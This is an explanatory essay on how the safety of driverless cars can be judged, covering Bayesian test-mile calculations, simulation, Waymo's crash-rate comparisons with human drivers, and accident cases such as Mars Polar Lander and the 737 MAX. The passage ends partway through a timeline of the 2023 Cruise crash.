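An assessor needs a way to use prior beliefs without overstating them. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors could defend one, and when a test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on which prior they chose. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the least favorable prior consistent with them.

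*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to the RAND question. Before road testing, its assessor is 90% confident that the car has met an engineering goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers, which means at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile. The assessor is also certain that the rate is not below 10⁻¹⁵, because tyres and engines occasionally fail however good the software is.

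Infinitely many priors fit these two statements. The method finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after the test, in this case the claim that the car is no worse than a human driver. For a test without deaths, the worst prior puts 90% of the belief exactly on the goal and the remaining 10% just above the human rate. A car slightly worse than a human is the unacceptable car that a clean record takes longest to rule out. With g for the goal and h for the human rate, the assessor's confidence after n clean miles is at least

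0.9 exp(−gn) / (0.9 exp(−gn) + 0.1 exp(−hn))

This reaches 95% confidence at 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence that the system meets the goal needs 476 million miles. By the same formula, one who starts at 50% needs 273 million, almost exactly the RAND figure, and one who starts at 95% needs none.

So the method saves a lot of driving, but only for an assessor who was already nearly convinced. Being 90% sure that an untested car is 100 times safer than human drivers is a strong belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by conventional means. This is reasonable, though a backup can prevent only the accidents it recognises in time. The method does at least make the belief explicit, so a regulator can challenge it. It also cannot support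 any claim stronger than the engineering goal, however many clean miles the car drives.

One death raises the total distance needed to support the same claim to about 1.6 billion miles, more than 20 times the distance without a death. This is because the worst prior now puts the 90% at the lowest rate allowed, 10⁻¹⁵, instead of at the goal. Under that prior, a car that met the goal would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that this car has not met it. The assessor need not believe this, but it is consistent with the two stated beliefs.

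That figure depends on the lowest possible rate, which the assessor probably chose with little thought. If the assessor had set it at 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻¹⁵, the total would be about 920 million miles. Both values are far below any rate that matters in practice, and nobody can measure either.

### What the failure record leaves out

The calculation is conservative only with respect to the data used in it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that checks each manoeuvre the driving software proposes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a danger. Some logs record which of these happened, and others record only that the monitor failed.

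The two kinds of log lead to the same conclusion as long as the monitor never fails, but to very different ones after a single failure. In one example, the monitor failed after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor with the coarse log then needed roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one who knew the type of failure needed about 10 trillion. With weaker prior beliefs, no number of correct decisions was enough to regain it.

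More detailed records can make an assessor more doubtful. Suppose a detailed log shows that the monitor missed a danger. The assessor then has to consider that a good monitor might almost never miss one, in which case this monitor is probably not good. An assessor who sees only the coarse log has no reason to consider missed dangers separately, so the "worst case" calculated from it leaves out a worse one. Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every combination of failure types consistent with the coarse log and using the lowest confidence that results.

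The most extreme results come from allowing that a good monitor might *never* make one type of error, which few engineers would believe. The decision counts are also illustrative, and the paper does not convert them into numbers of crashes. But the direction of the error matters for regulation, because a company with vague records can appear to recover from a failure sooner than one with good records.

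Good records can be hard to make. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, someone has to work out what would have happened without the braking, usually in a simulation that may be wrong.

### Updates and new cities

The calculations above all treat past miles as a sample of future miles, which assumes that the software and the conditions of use stay the same and that companies record failures correctly. Most also assume that each mile's outcome is independent of the others. But a storm or a confusing set of roadworks can cause several failures in a row, and a long run without failures might mean only that easy conditions lasted a long time. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that an assessor who doubts this independence, and who starts with too little confidence in the system, can eventually become less confident as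 tests without failures accumulate.

Frequent updates are harder to deal with. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a week and gets new software every four weeks drives 20 million miles on each version. If each version is judged only on its own miles, 20 million miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that the death rate is no more than 15 per 100 million miles, which is about 14 times the human rate. The fleet could drive for decades without enough evidence to show that any one version is as safe as a human driver.

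The company could instead pool the miles from every version. If the updates mostly improve the car, the pooled record will understate its current safety. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. A long trend of improvement doesn't rule out a bad fix in the latest version, because the trend would look the same until that version had its first accident.

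Zhao and colleagues worked out a compromise, in which the assessor states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose that the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles it needed:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the remaining 1% of doubt adds 19 million miles to the testing required. If the assessor is only 80% confident, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. This is because the assessor began with 90% confidence that the old version had met the engineering goal, but knows the new one only by comparison. In the worst case, the old version was superb and the new one is slightly worse than a human driver, and no number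 of miles driven by the old version would be evidence against that possibility.

The same table applies to a car that moves to a new city with its software unchanged. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example of a smaller change, in which a car stays in the same city while winter turns to summer. The assessor in the example is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because adverse conditions make up 9% of summer driving situations and 14% of winter ones. A thousand winter situations without a failure then provide as much evidence as about 120 failure-free summer ones. Further winter evidence adds less and less, because it cannot remove the 10% doubt about summer.

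The argument is easier to make in this example because the conditions change from harder to easier and the claim is modest, at less than one failure per thousand situations. A company expanding from a sunny city to a snowy one would need a different argument or a lot of new test driving.

Strigini thinks the calculations are useful even though real fleets break these assumptions. If a claim would be unjustified even in a world where nothing changed and every mile counted, it is certainly unjustified in the real one. The formulas are therefore useful for exposing overconfidence, even if they can rarely be used to certify a particular fleet.

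Companies can also release a new version in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe schemes in which a few cars run the new version first, and their miles without incident justify adding more cars. The first stage still relies on prior belief that the version is safe, but keeping the fleet small limits the harm if that belief is wrong.

### Scenarios and simulation

By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles of driving. That would be close to the 11 billion miles Kalra and Paddock said were needed, if simulated miles were as good evidence of safety as real ones.

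Most developers use scenario-based testing rather than simulating ordinary driving mile by mile. The car faces selected situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, in a simulator, on a test track or on the road. Because most real miles are uneventful, developers hope that a few thousand difficult scenarios will reveal as much as millions of miles of driving.

An overlapping group of researchers, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that this hope lacks statistical support. Developers have no principled rule for when to stop, and a high coverage score, which measures how much of a list of scenarios they have tried, does not say how often the car will crash. To estimate that, they would have to weight the results by how common each kind of scenario is:

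overall failure probability = Σ (failure probability in each kind of scenario × its share of real driving)

If a car fails 1% of the time when a child runs into the road, and this happens in one in 100,000 driving situations, it adds one failure per 10 million situations to the total. The total is easy to calculate once the frequency of each kind of situation is known, but these frequencies have to be measured on real roads and vary from city to city. The estimate also omits any kind of situation that nobody thought of, even if it causes crashes.

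Ordinary driving sometimes finds important faults sooner than scenario testing does. Zhao and colleagues compared the two approaches on a car with a single fault that appears in only one kind of scenario. Testing 100 kinds of scenario equally will usually find the fault sooner than ordinary driving if the faulty kind makes up much less than 1% of real situations, and later if it makes up much more. Some faults in large computer systems appear only about once in 5,000 years of running. A tester can fix many of these without making the system noticeably safer, whereas ordinary driving tends to find the most frequent faults first.

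A tester who uses simulation must also check whether the simulator behaves like the road. The same paper gives a hypothetical example. A car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road, a rate of 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated scenarios, or 2.25%. The tester wants 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but the calculation gives only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises this to 91%. After engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, which just meets the 95% requirement. The tester then runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and estimates a near-miss rate of 2.8%, with a 95% interval from about 2.7% to 3.0%.

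The narrow interval describes the simulator. The 500 road scenarios alone are compatible with anything from about 1.8% to 5%, and more simulation does not narrow that range. Near misses are also common enough to check the simulator against road data. But a small road sample will almost always contain no deaths, and so will a similar sample from a bad simulator, so the two will match anyway. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that trust in a simulator must also come from the quality of its physical models and its development.

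Standards still rely on real driving. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault, uses the same constant-rate statistics to set a test distance in a worked example for automatic emergency braking. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed proposed ways to shorten such tests and found gaps or other serious shortcomings in all of them. None could fully replace driving on real roads. They also quote a draft standard that suggests testing cars that drive themselves in some conditions over about as many miles as driver-assistance systems. The usual calculation would require an infeasible distance for the more automated cars, so the suggestion seems to reflect how far companies can practically drive more than what the statistics require.

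Simulation is still valuable for finding faults and for checking that an update has not brought back old ones. It can also supply some of the prior belief that conservative Bayesian inference needs. If good simulation results raise an assessor's confidence in the engineering goal from 50% to 90%, they save about 200 million miles of road testing. The assessor then has to justify both the 90% figure and the reliance on the simulator.

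## What do driverless car crash rates show?

A company can prove little about rare harms before release, but once its cars have driven far enough, anyone can count the crashes. The case for judging safety by that count is strong. A crash that injures someone goes into the record whether a sensor broke, the software misread a junction or two drivers misunderstood each other, so the record covers hazards that no engineer thought to look for. It also doesn't depend on how persuasively a company describes its design. Researchers have long judged other car technologies this way, including electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking. Smart Cities Dive reported that Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state road safety officials, wants people to judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles rather than by one viral video.

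### Waymo's record

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes in which an airbag went off were also 82% less frequent. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

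The size of the reduction varies a good deal with the type of crash:

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Kalra and Paddock estimated that it would take 161 million miles to show a 20% reduction in reported injuries. Waymo has driven well beyond that, and its reduction is 82%. With roughly 180 injury crashes in the record, chance alone could move that figure by only about three percentage points either way. The human crash rate used for comparison is much less certain.

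### How the human benchmark works

Waymo's data on its own crashes comes from the reports it has to file with NHTSA. It counts a crash as an injury crash if anyone involved was hurt, whether or not they were in its car and whoever was to blame. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records of human crashes don't list untouched vehicles either. This keeps the Waymo and human data consistent, but the comparison would leave out a crash in which a Waymo made two other cars swerve into each other.

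The human figures come from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the same areas, and cover only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them for a separate comparison.

The human and robotaxi rates both count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then run into each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company normally records only its own car's involvement in a collision, so its rate resembles the second figure. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so an analyst who compared that rate with human crashes per mile would make a robotaxi that crashes as often as the average driver look almost twice as dangerous.

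Waymo then adjusts for location, because human crash rates are higher in dense parts of a city, where robotaxis do much of their driving. It weights the human crash rate in each small area by the miles its own cars drove there. If humans had six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and 80% of Waymo's miles were downtown, the benchmark would be 5.2 crashes per million miles. Without the adjustment, it would be 2.8 if humans did only 20% of their driving downtown.

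The last adjustment is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, whereas robotaxi companies must report all of theirs. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate by nearly half. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The estimate is national and may not fit these cities. Waymo does not correct the figures for airbags and serious injuries in this way, so they may understate the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

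Waymo's comparison with human drivers still can't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, because the human mileage data are annual averages. It also pools all of Waymo's software versions, which gives more statistical power but could hide a bad release. The benchmark is the average driver, including drunk and distracted ones, because nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. If careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be about 64% lower than theirs. Waymo's advantage over average drivers would disappear only if the benchmark were more than five times the true rate.

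### Checks on Waymo's figures

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published an earlier, peer-reviewed version of the analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, which covered 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, its main results included 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer intersection crashes and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. The reductions have persisted as the mileage has grown almost fivefold, but Waymo also conducted this earlier research, using the same methods.

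The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. To account for crashes that human drivers don't report, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, excluded crashes from the driverless total instead of adding estimated ones to the human total. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless and test vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own result.

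The breakdowns by city and crash type are weaker evidence. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and slightly higher in Austin, where it drove about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. The Austin figure is based on two crashes. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this is based on three crashes, and the confidence interval runs from 62% lower to more than three times as high.

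Teoh and colleagues also point out that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the car drives no better. This can't explain the whole difference, since the cars also have far fewer crashes with pedestrians, and airbags go off in an empty Waymo as in a full one.

Insurance claims provide evidence that doesn't depend on police reports. In a study led by the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers over 3.8 million miles, and no bodily-injury claims. A follow-up covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that it found nine property-damage claims (88% fewer) and two bodily-injury claims (92% fewer). With only two bodily-injury claims, the reduction could plausibly be anything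 from about 70% to 99%, assuming the benchmark is exact. Liability claims also concern harm for which somebody holds Waymo responsible, so they are weaker evidence of how well its cars avoid crashes caused by other people's mistakes.

Insurers have to predict claims for cities and software that crash data doesn't yet cover. Jang built a statistical model to do this from 648 Waymo crashes in four cities. Even after 116 million miles, the model gave each city's own record a weight of only 12% to 46% and drew the rest of the estimate from the wider portfolio. An average over five cities is therefore only a rough guide to the crash rate in a sixth.

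### Crash counts without mileage

All the American crash studies except those using insurance claims depend on NHTSA's Standing General Order. Companies have to report a crash if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Until June 2025, the order covered almost any physical contact. In one report, a car scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Several companies often reported the same crash, so Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents before their analysis.

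The amended order took effect on 16 June 2025. It sets a minimum for property damage, close to the threshold at which drivers must call the police, and no longer requires several companies to report the same crash. Companies with nothing to report no longer have to say so every month. NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of some types of crash that it had seldom followed up, or in which the automation was unlikely to have played a meaningful part. Companies must still report most of the crashes they had to report before, including those with an injury or an airbag deployment, so the change should do little harm to injury statistics. However, the lost reports of minor scrapes could have given early signs of a new fault, because minor crashes are more common than serious ones.

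The reports don't include mileage, so the 517 alleged ADS crashes could represent very different crash rates. If the cars drove 100 million miles between June and the end of 2025, they had about five crashes per million miles, and if they drove 200 million, about half that. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with AI incidents generally. A raw count depends on how often people report harm, how much they use the system, and how often each use does harm.

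Crash counts can be misleading. Waymo's driverless cars had 16 police-reportable crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, according to Teoh and colleagues. The count nearly tripled, but the rate per mile fell by a third because mileage grew even faster. A later fall in the national count could be just as misleading, because companies now report fewer minor crashes.

Waymo is the only American operator that publishes enough mileage for these comparisons. Others publish little or none, and no national rule requires them to. Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 police-reportable driverless crashes in the same study, but Teoh and colleagues could not calculate its crash rate. A company with a poor record has little reason to volunteer its mileage, so the published rates may well come from the best operator and may not apply to others. Teoh and colleagues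 want NHTSA to require mileage by month and place, with driverless and supervised driving listed separately.

Studies can include other operators by comparing the kinds of crash their cars have, rather than the number. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, based on the companies' descriptions. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human crashes. The share of single-vehicle crashes was also much smaller. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the other vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times it was hit, whereas the two numbers are equal for human drivers.

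These shares cannot show that a fleet is safer, because a fleet that had twice as many crashes of every kind would have the same shares. The companies also wrote the descriptions themselves. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the language model identified only seven of them as such. Jang therefore used the recorded points of contact for the rear-end result. Without Waymo, the rear-end result is similar, at 14 times per 100, but the interval runs from zero to 45.

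### What the record shows about deaths

Human driving in the United States causes roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so it would cause about three deaths over 271 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in fatalities and does not report them separately.

Press and crash reports describe at least two fatal crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars up to June 2026. In San Francisco on 19 January 2025, according to SegmentFault, a speeding car hit a Waymo stopped at a red light, starting a six-car pile-up that killed one person and injured five. In Tempe, Arizona, on 14 September 2025, a motorcycle hit the rear left corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn right and giving way to a pedestrian, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA, which appears in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The rider fell into the next lane, where another car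 ran him over and drove away, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a third death, in Dallas in August 2026, after the period of Waymo's analysis. A car struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

Other drivers seem to have started all three crashes. The crashes still belong in the comparison, because the human figures also include cars that other people ran into. Two deaths, where human drivers would average about three, is weak evidence either way, since human drivers would have two or fewer over this distance about 37% of the time. The record is compatible with a death rate from about a tenth of the human rate to nearly twice it.

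Local figures are somewhat more favourable to Waymo. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, with freeways excluded, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. The rate is higher than the national death rate partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each driver. At this rate, human drivers would average six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance, and would have two or fewer only about 6% of the time. This suggests that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers, but one fatal crash missing from the press reports would weaken the evidence considerably.

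Other evidence also suggests that Waymo's cars will kill fewer people. Their driving isn't impaired by alcohol or texting, and they keep to the speed limit. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. In simulation, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced a driver who had been responding to someone else. But humans had caused these crashes, so the simulations could not reveal kinds of fatal crash that only a driverless car would cause.

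### Objections to a single net figure

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) accept that driverless cars should do less harm overall than human drivers, but they do not think this is enough. Their first objection is that a fair human baseline is hard to build. In Pennsylvania, for example, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. Differences between cars also complicate the comparison. Suppose a new automated car has 10% fewer deaths than the average car on the road, which is 12 years old, but the whole improvement comes from its automatic emergency brakes. The computer driver could then be worse than a person driving the same car, but the benefit of the brakes would mask this.

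This is a good objection to a claimed reduction of 10%, but it is much weaker against one of 80% or 90%, particularly where analysts have matched the roads and compared newer cars. The larger insurance study also compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and Waymo's reductions shrank only from 88% to 86% for property damage and from 92% to 90% for bodily injury.

A second problem is that the total can fall while the risk to some people rises. Koopman and Widen describe hypothetical cars that halve total deaths but double pedestrian deaths. In a more extreme version, the victims are all children getting on or off school buses. Waymo's record shows no such shift onto pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists as groups, because injury crashes involving each group are at least 80% rarer. But the published figures don't separate out children, road workers or people in wheelchairs, and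 there may be too few crashes involving them to measure a difference.

Koopman and Widen's remaining objection is about negligence. In court, a spotless 40-year record does not excuse a driver who runs a red light and kills someone. They argue that halving the death rate should not excuse the company behind a computer driver either. Its cars can have a low average crash rate and still have a few crashes that any competent driver would have avoided, and that the company could perhaps have prevented at reasonable cost.

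They would require driverless cars to have fewer at-fault crashes than human drivers, and also fewer crashes in total. The second requirement matters because a robotaxi that brakes for no visible reason might be hit from behind twice as often as a human-driven car without ever being legally at fault. Waymo's published comparison covers only the requirement on total crashes, because it does not assign fault. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 crashes. They also found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven ones, though with only 13 such crashes the difference could just about be due to chance.

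### The cost of delay

The main argument against demanding more than a lower total is that people die while driverless cars are delayed. In a statement published in Colorado DOT's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Adkins complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept the deaths human drivers cause. Kalra and Groves made the argument quantitatively in a 2017 RAND report. They compared releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that early release would prevent more harm. Koopman and Widen credit the report with popularising the idea that a 10% improvement is enough.

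Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and human drivers would be involved in about 3,800 deaths over a tenth of that distance. If driverless cars drove those miles instead and were 10% safer, they would prevent about 380 deaths a year. By this rough estimate, waiting five years for better cars would lead to about 1,900 more deaths, unless releasing the first cars delayed the better ones.

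But someone has to know that the first cars are 10% safer, and showing this for deaths takes roughly 50 billion miles of driving, by the formula for test length given earlier. If the cars were instead 10% more dangerous than human drivers, they would cause about 60 extra deaths over that distance. A utilitarian might accept that risk if the cars were more likely to be better than worse. Koopman and Widen call this ethically controversial because it puts today's road users at risk for the benefit of future ones.

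Early release can also cause delay. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian in 2023. Teoh and colleagues say these two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down the companies' programmes. Modellers who assume that cars stay on the road and keep improving after a bad crash will overstate the benefit of releasing them early.

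For Waymo the case against delay is much stronger, because its reduction in injuries is large and several studies have measured it. Waymo estimated that its cars, then driving just over 4 million miles a week, prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days. On that estimate, suspending the service for a year would result in about 45 more such crashes if people drove the same distance instead. Some passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus, so robotaxis also add traffic. But with an injury-crash rate 82% lower than that of human drivers, the service would increase the total number of injury crashes only if fewer than 18% of its miles replaced human driving.

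This is a reason to keep the cars running, but not to leave a known fault in them, since companies can often correct software while the fleet stays in service. It also applies only where someone has measured the benefit. If a company does not publish its mileage, nobody outside it can tell whether suspending its cars would increase or reduce deaths.

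## How can a system cause harm when nothing has failed?

Crash statistics cover every kind of cause, but only after the crashes have happened. Before release, engineers must predict how a system might hurt someone, and their most common methods, such as fault trees that use failure rates, start from parts that break. Nancy Leveson has argued for decades that these methods miss accidents in which no part fails.

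### Leveson's argument

Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) starts from the idea that parts can cause an accident together while each works as intended. It gives the example of a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water into a condenser. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong, the computer should leave its settings alone and sound an alarm. One day it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and froze the settings. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, a relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the air.

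The low oil was arguably a minor fault, but low oil in a gearbox does not by itself release chemicals. The computer and the valve worked as their designers had specified, and a more reliable computer would also have frozen the settings. Leveson calls this a "system accident", a term she takes from the sociologist Charles Perrow.

Her second premise is that software executes its instructions even when they are wrong for the situation. Software is a design without a physical form, so it doesn't wear out or snap, and Leveson doubts that it makes sense to speak of a design failing. She complains that many fault trees contain a box labelled "Software Fails". An analyst has no obvious way to find a probability for that box, and the label doesn't specify what the software might do.

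The third premise is that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson reports that she has seen hundreds of software-related accidents in 40 years, none of them caused by programmers wrongly implementing requirements that were correct, complete and safe. If so, neither testing the programs against their requirements nor proving mathematically that they met them would have prevented these accidents.

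This premise is the weakest, because an investigator can redescribe almost any bug as a gap in the requirements. Other experts classify such accidents differently. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA blames several driverless crashes on human errors in coding. In one of these crashes, a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. Its software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of a normal bus and had rejected lidar data that located the bus correctly. This could be a coding error, a missing requirement about long buses, or a poor model. Leveson's conclusion requires only that no hardware broke, which is true under all three descriptions.

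The conclusion is that adding up the failure probabilities of parts leaves these accidents out. An accident either involves a failure or doesn't, so

P(accident) = P(accident with a failure) + P(accident without a failure)

Component failure rates help to estimate only the rate of harm caused by failures, not the rate of harm that occurs when nothing has failed. Suppose the first rate is one in a billion per hour and the second is one in a million. Making every component ten times more reliable would then leave the total almost unchanged.

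The logic is sound, but it does not show how large the second term is. Leveson says that virtually every accident she has examined involved a system whose probabilistic risk assessment had ruled that accident out. This evidence is striking but one-sided, because systems whose assessments were right do not produce accident reports. Individual accidents can't show how common the problem is either, but we can use them to check what a failure analysis would have caught.

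### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost contact with the Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, as it was about to land. Radio signals took many minutes to reach Mars, so the spacecraft had to control its own descent. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, so that the software could then shut down the descent engines.

The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by the Special Review Board of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), reconstructs the probable sequence. The legs unfolded while the lander was still hanging from its parachute, about 1,500 metres up. Tests had shown that the jolt of unfolding could produce a brief false touchdown signal. The software accepted and stored any signal that lasted for two consecutive readings, a hundredth of a second apart. At about 40 metres, the software began to act on touchdown signals and shut down the engines because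 of the stored one. The lander then fell and hit the ground at about 50 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*.

The board had no flight data to confirm this, because the lander did not transmit during its descent. It found "compelling evidence" for the early shutdown but could not rule out other causes, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*.

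If the reconstruction is right, no hardware broke. The sensors responded to a jolt, as they had in tests, and the software met its written requirements, which did not mention false signals from the legs. Leveson therefore treats the loss as a pure system accident. The requirements for the lander as a whole did say that the software should not use the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground, but this condition was not fully carried over into the software requirements. As a result, the programmers wrote code that met the software requirements but violated those for the lander. Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) instead attributes the loss to missing code and inadequate testing. This explanation is also fair, because engineers ran a test that included unfolding the legs while the sensors were wired incorrectly, and they did not repeat that part of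 the test after correcting the wiring.

A failure analysis would have included a broken sensor or a stuck engine valve. It would probably have missed the false signals, and might have counted the three sensors as a strength. A signal from any one leg was enough to stop the engines, which protected the lander if the other two sensors failed. But it also meant there were three chances of a false signal stopping the engines. If each leg independently had a 50% chance of producing one, the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%.

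### Boeing 737 MAX

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. They are only partly an example of harm without failure, because each began with a false reading from a sensor.

Boeing had given the aircraft new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On the Indonesian flight, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high, an error investigators traced to a faulty calibration during an earlier repair. On the Ethiopian flight, the reading jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after take-off. On both flights, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, as Boeing had specified for a reading that high. The Indonesian crew countered it more than 20 times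 before they lost control.

Boeing's engineers had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. They rated the result "major", two grades below catastrophic, because they assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within a few seconds. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that the simulator tests behind this assumption had reproduced the tail movement that MCAS would cause, but not the false sensor reading that would cause MCAS to activate. In the accidents, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to pick out one problem amid several alarms.

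This accident was not entirely outside the scope of failure analysis, since a fault tree would have included the sensor. The problem was the severity rating. Under the FAA's guidance, a major condition may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, and the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe does not apply to it. If the sensor had given a badly wrong reading exactly that often, the design would have met the limit for a major condition but exceeded the limit for a catastrophic one by a factor of 10,000. An accurate calculation could still have supported the wrong decision, because the rating depended on an assumption about people.

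The MAX also provides some evidence for numerical analysis. In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, assuming that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly. The estimate was rough, but analysts correctly identified the danger once they knew which event to assess. The agency nevertheless relied on revised instructions to pilots while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash happened three months after the estimate.

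### The Cruise crash

Of these cases, the Cruise crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 most resembles those that regulators of driverless cars now face. The engineering consultancy Exponent wrote the most detailed account, a technical report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator.

A Cruise robotaxi without passengers and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her own signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The whole sequence took less than 12 seconds:

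| Time from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 seconds | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
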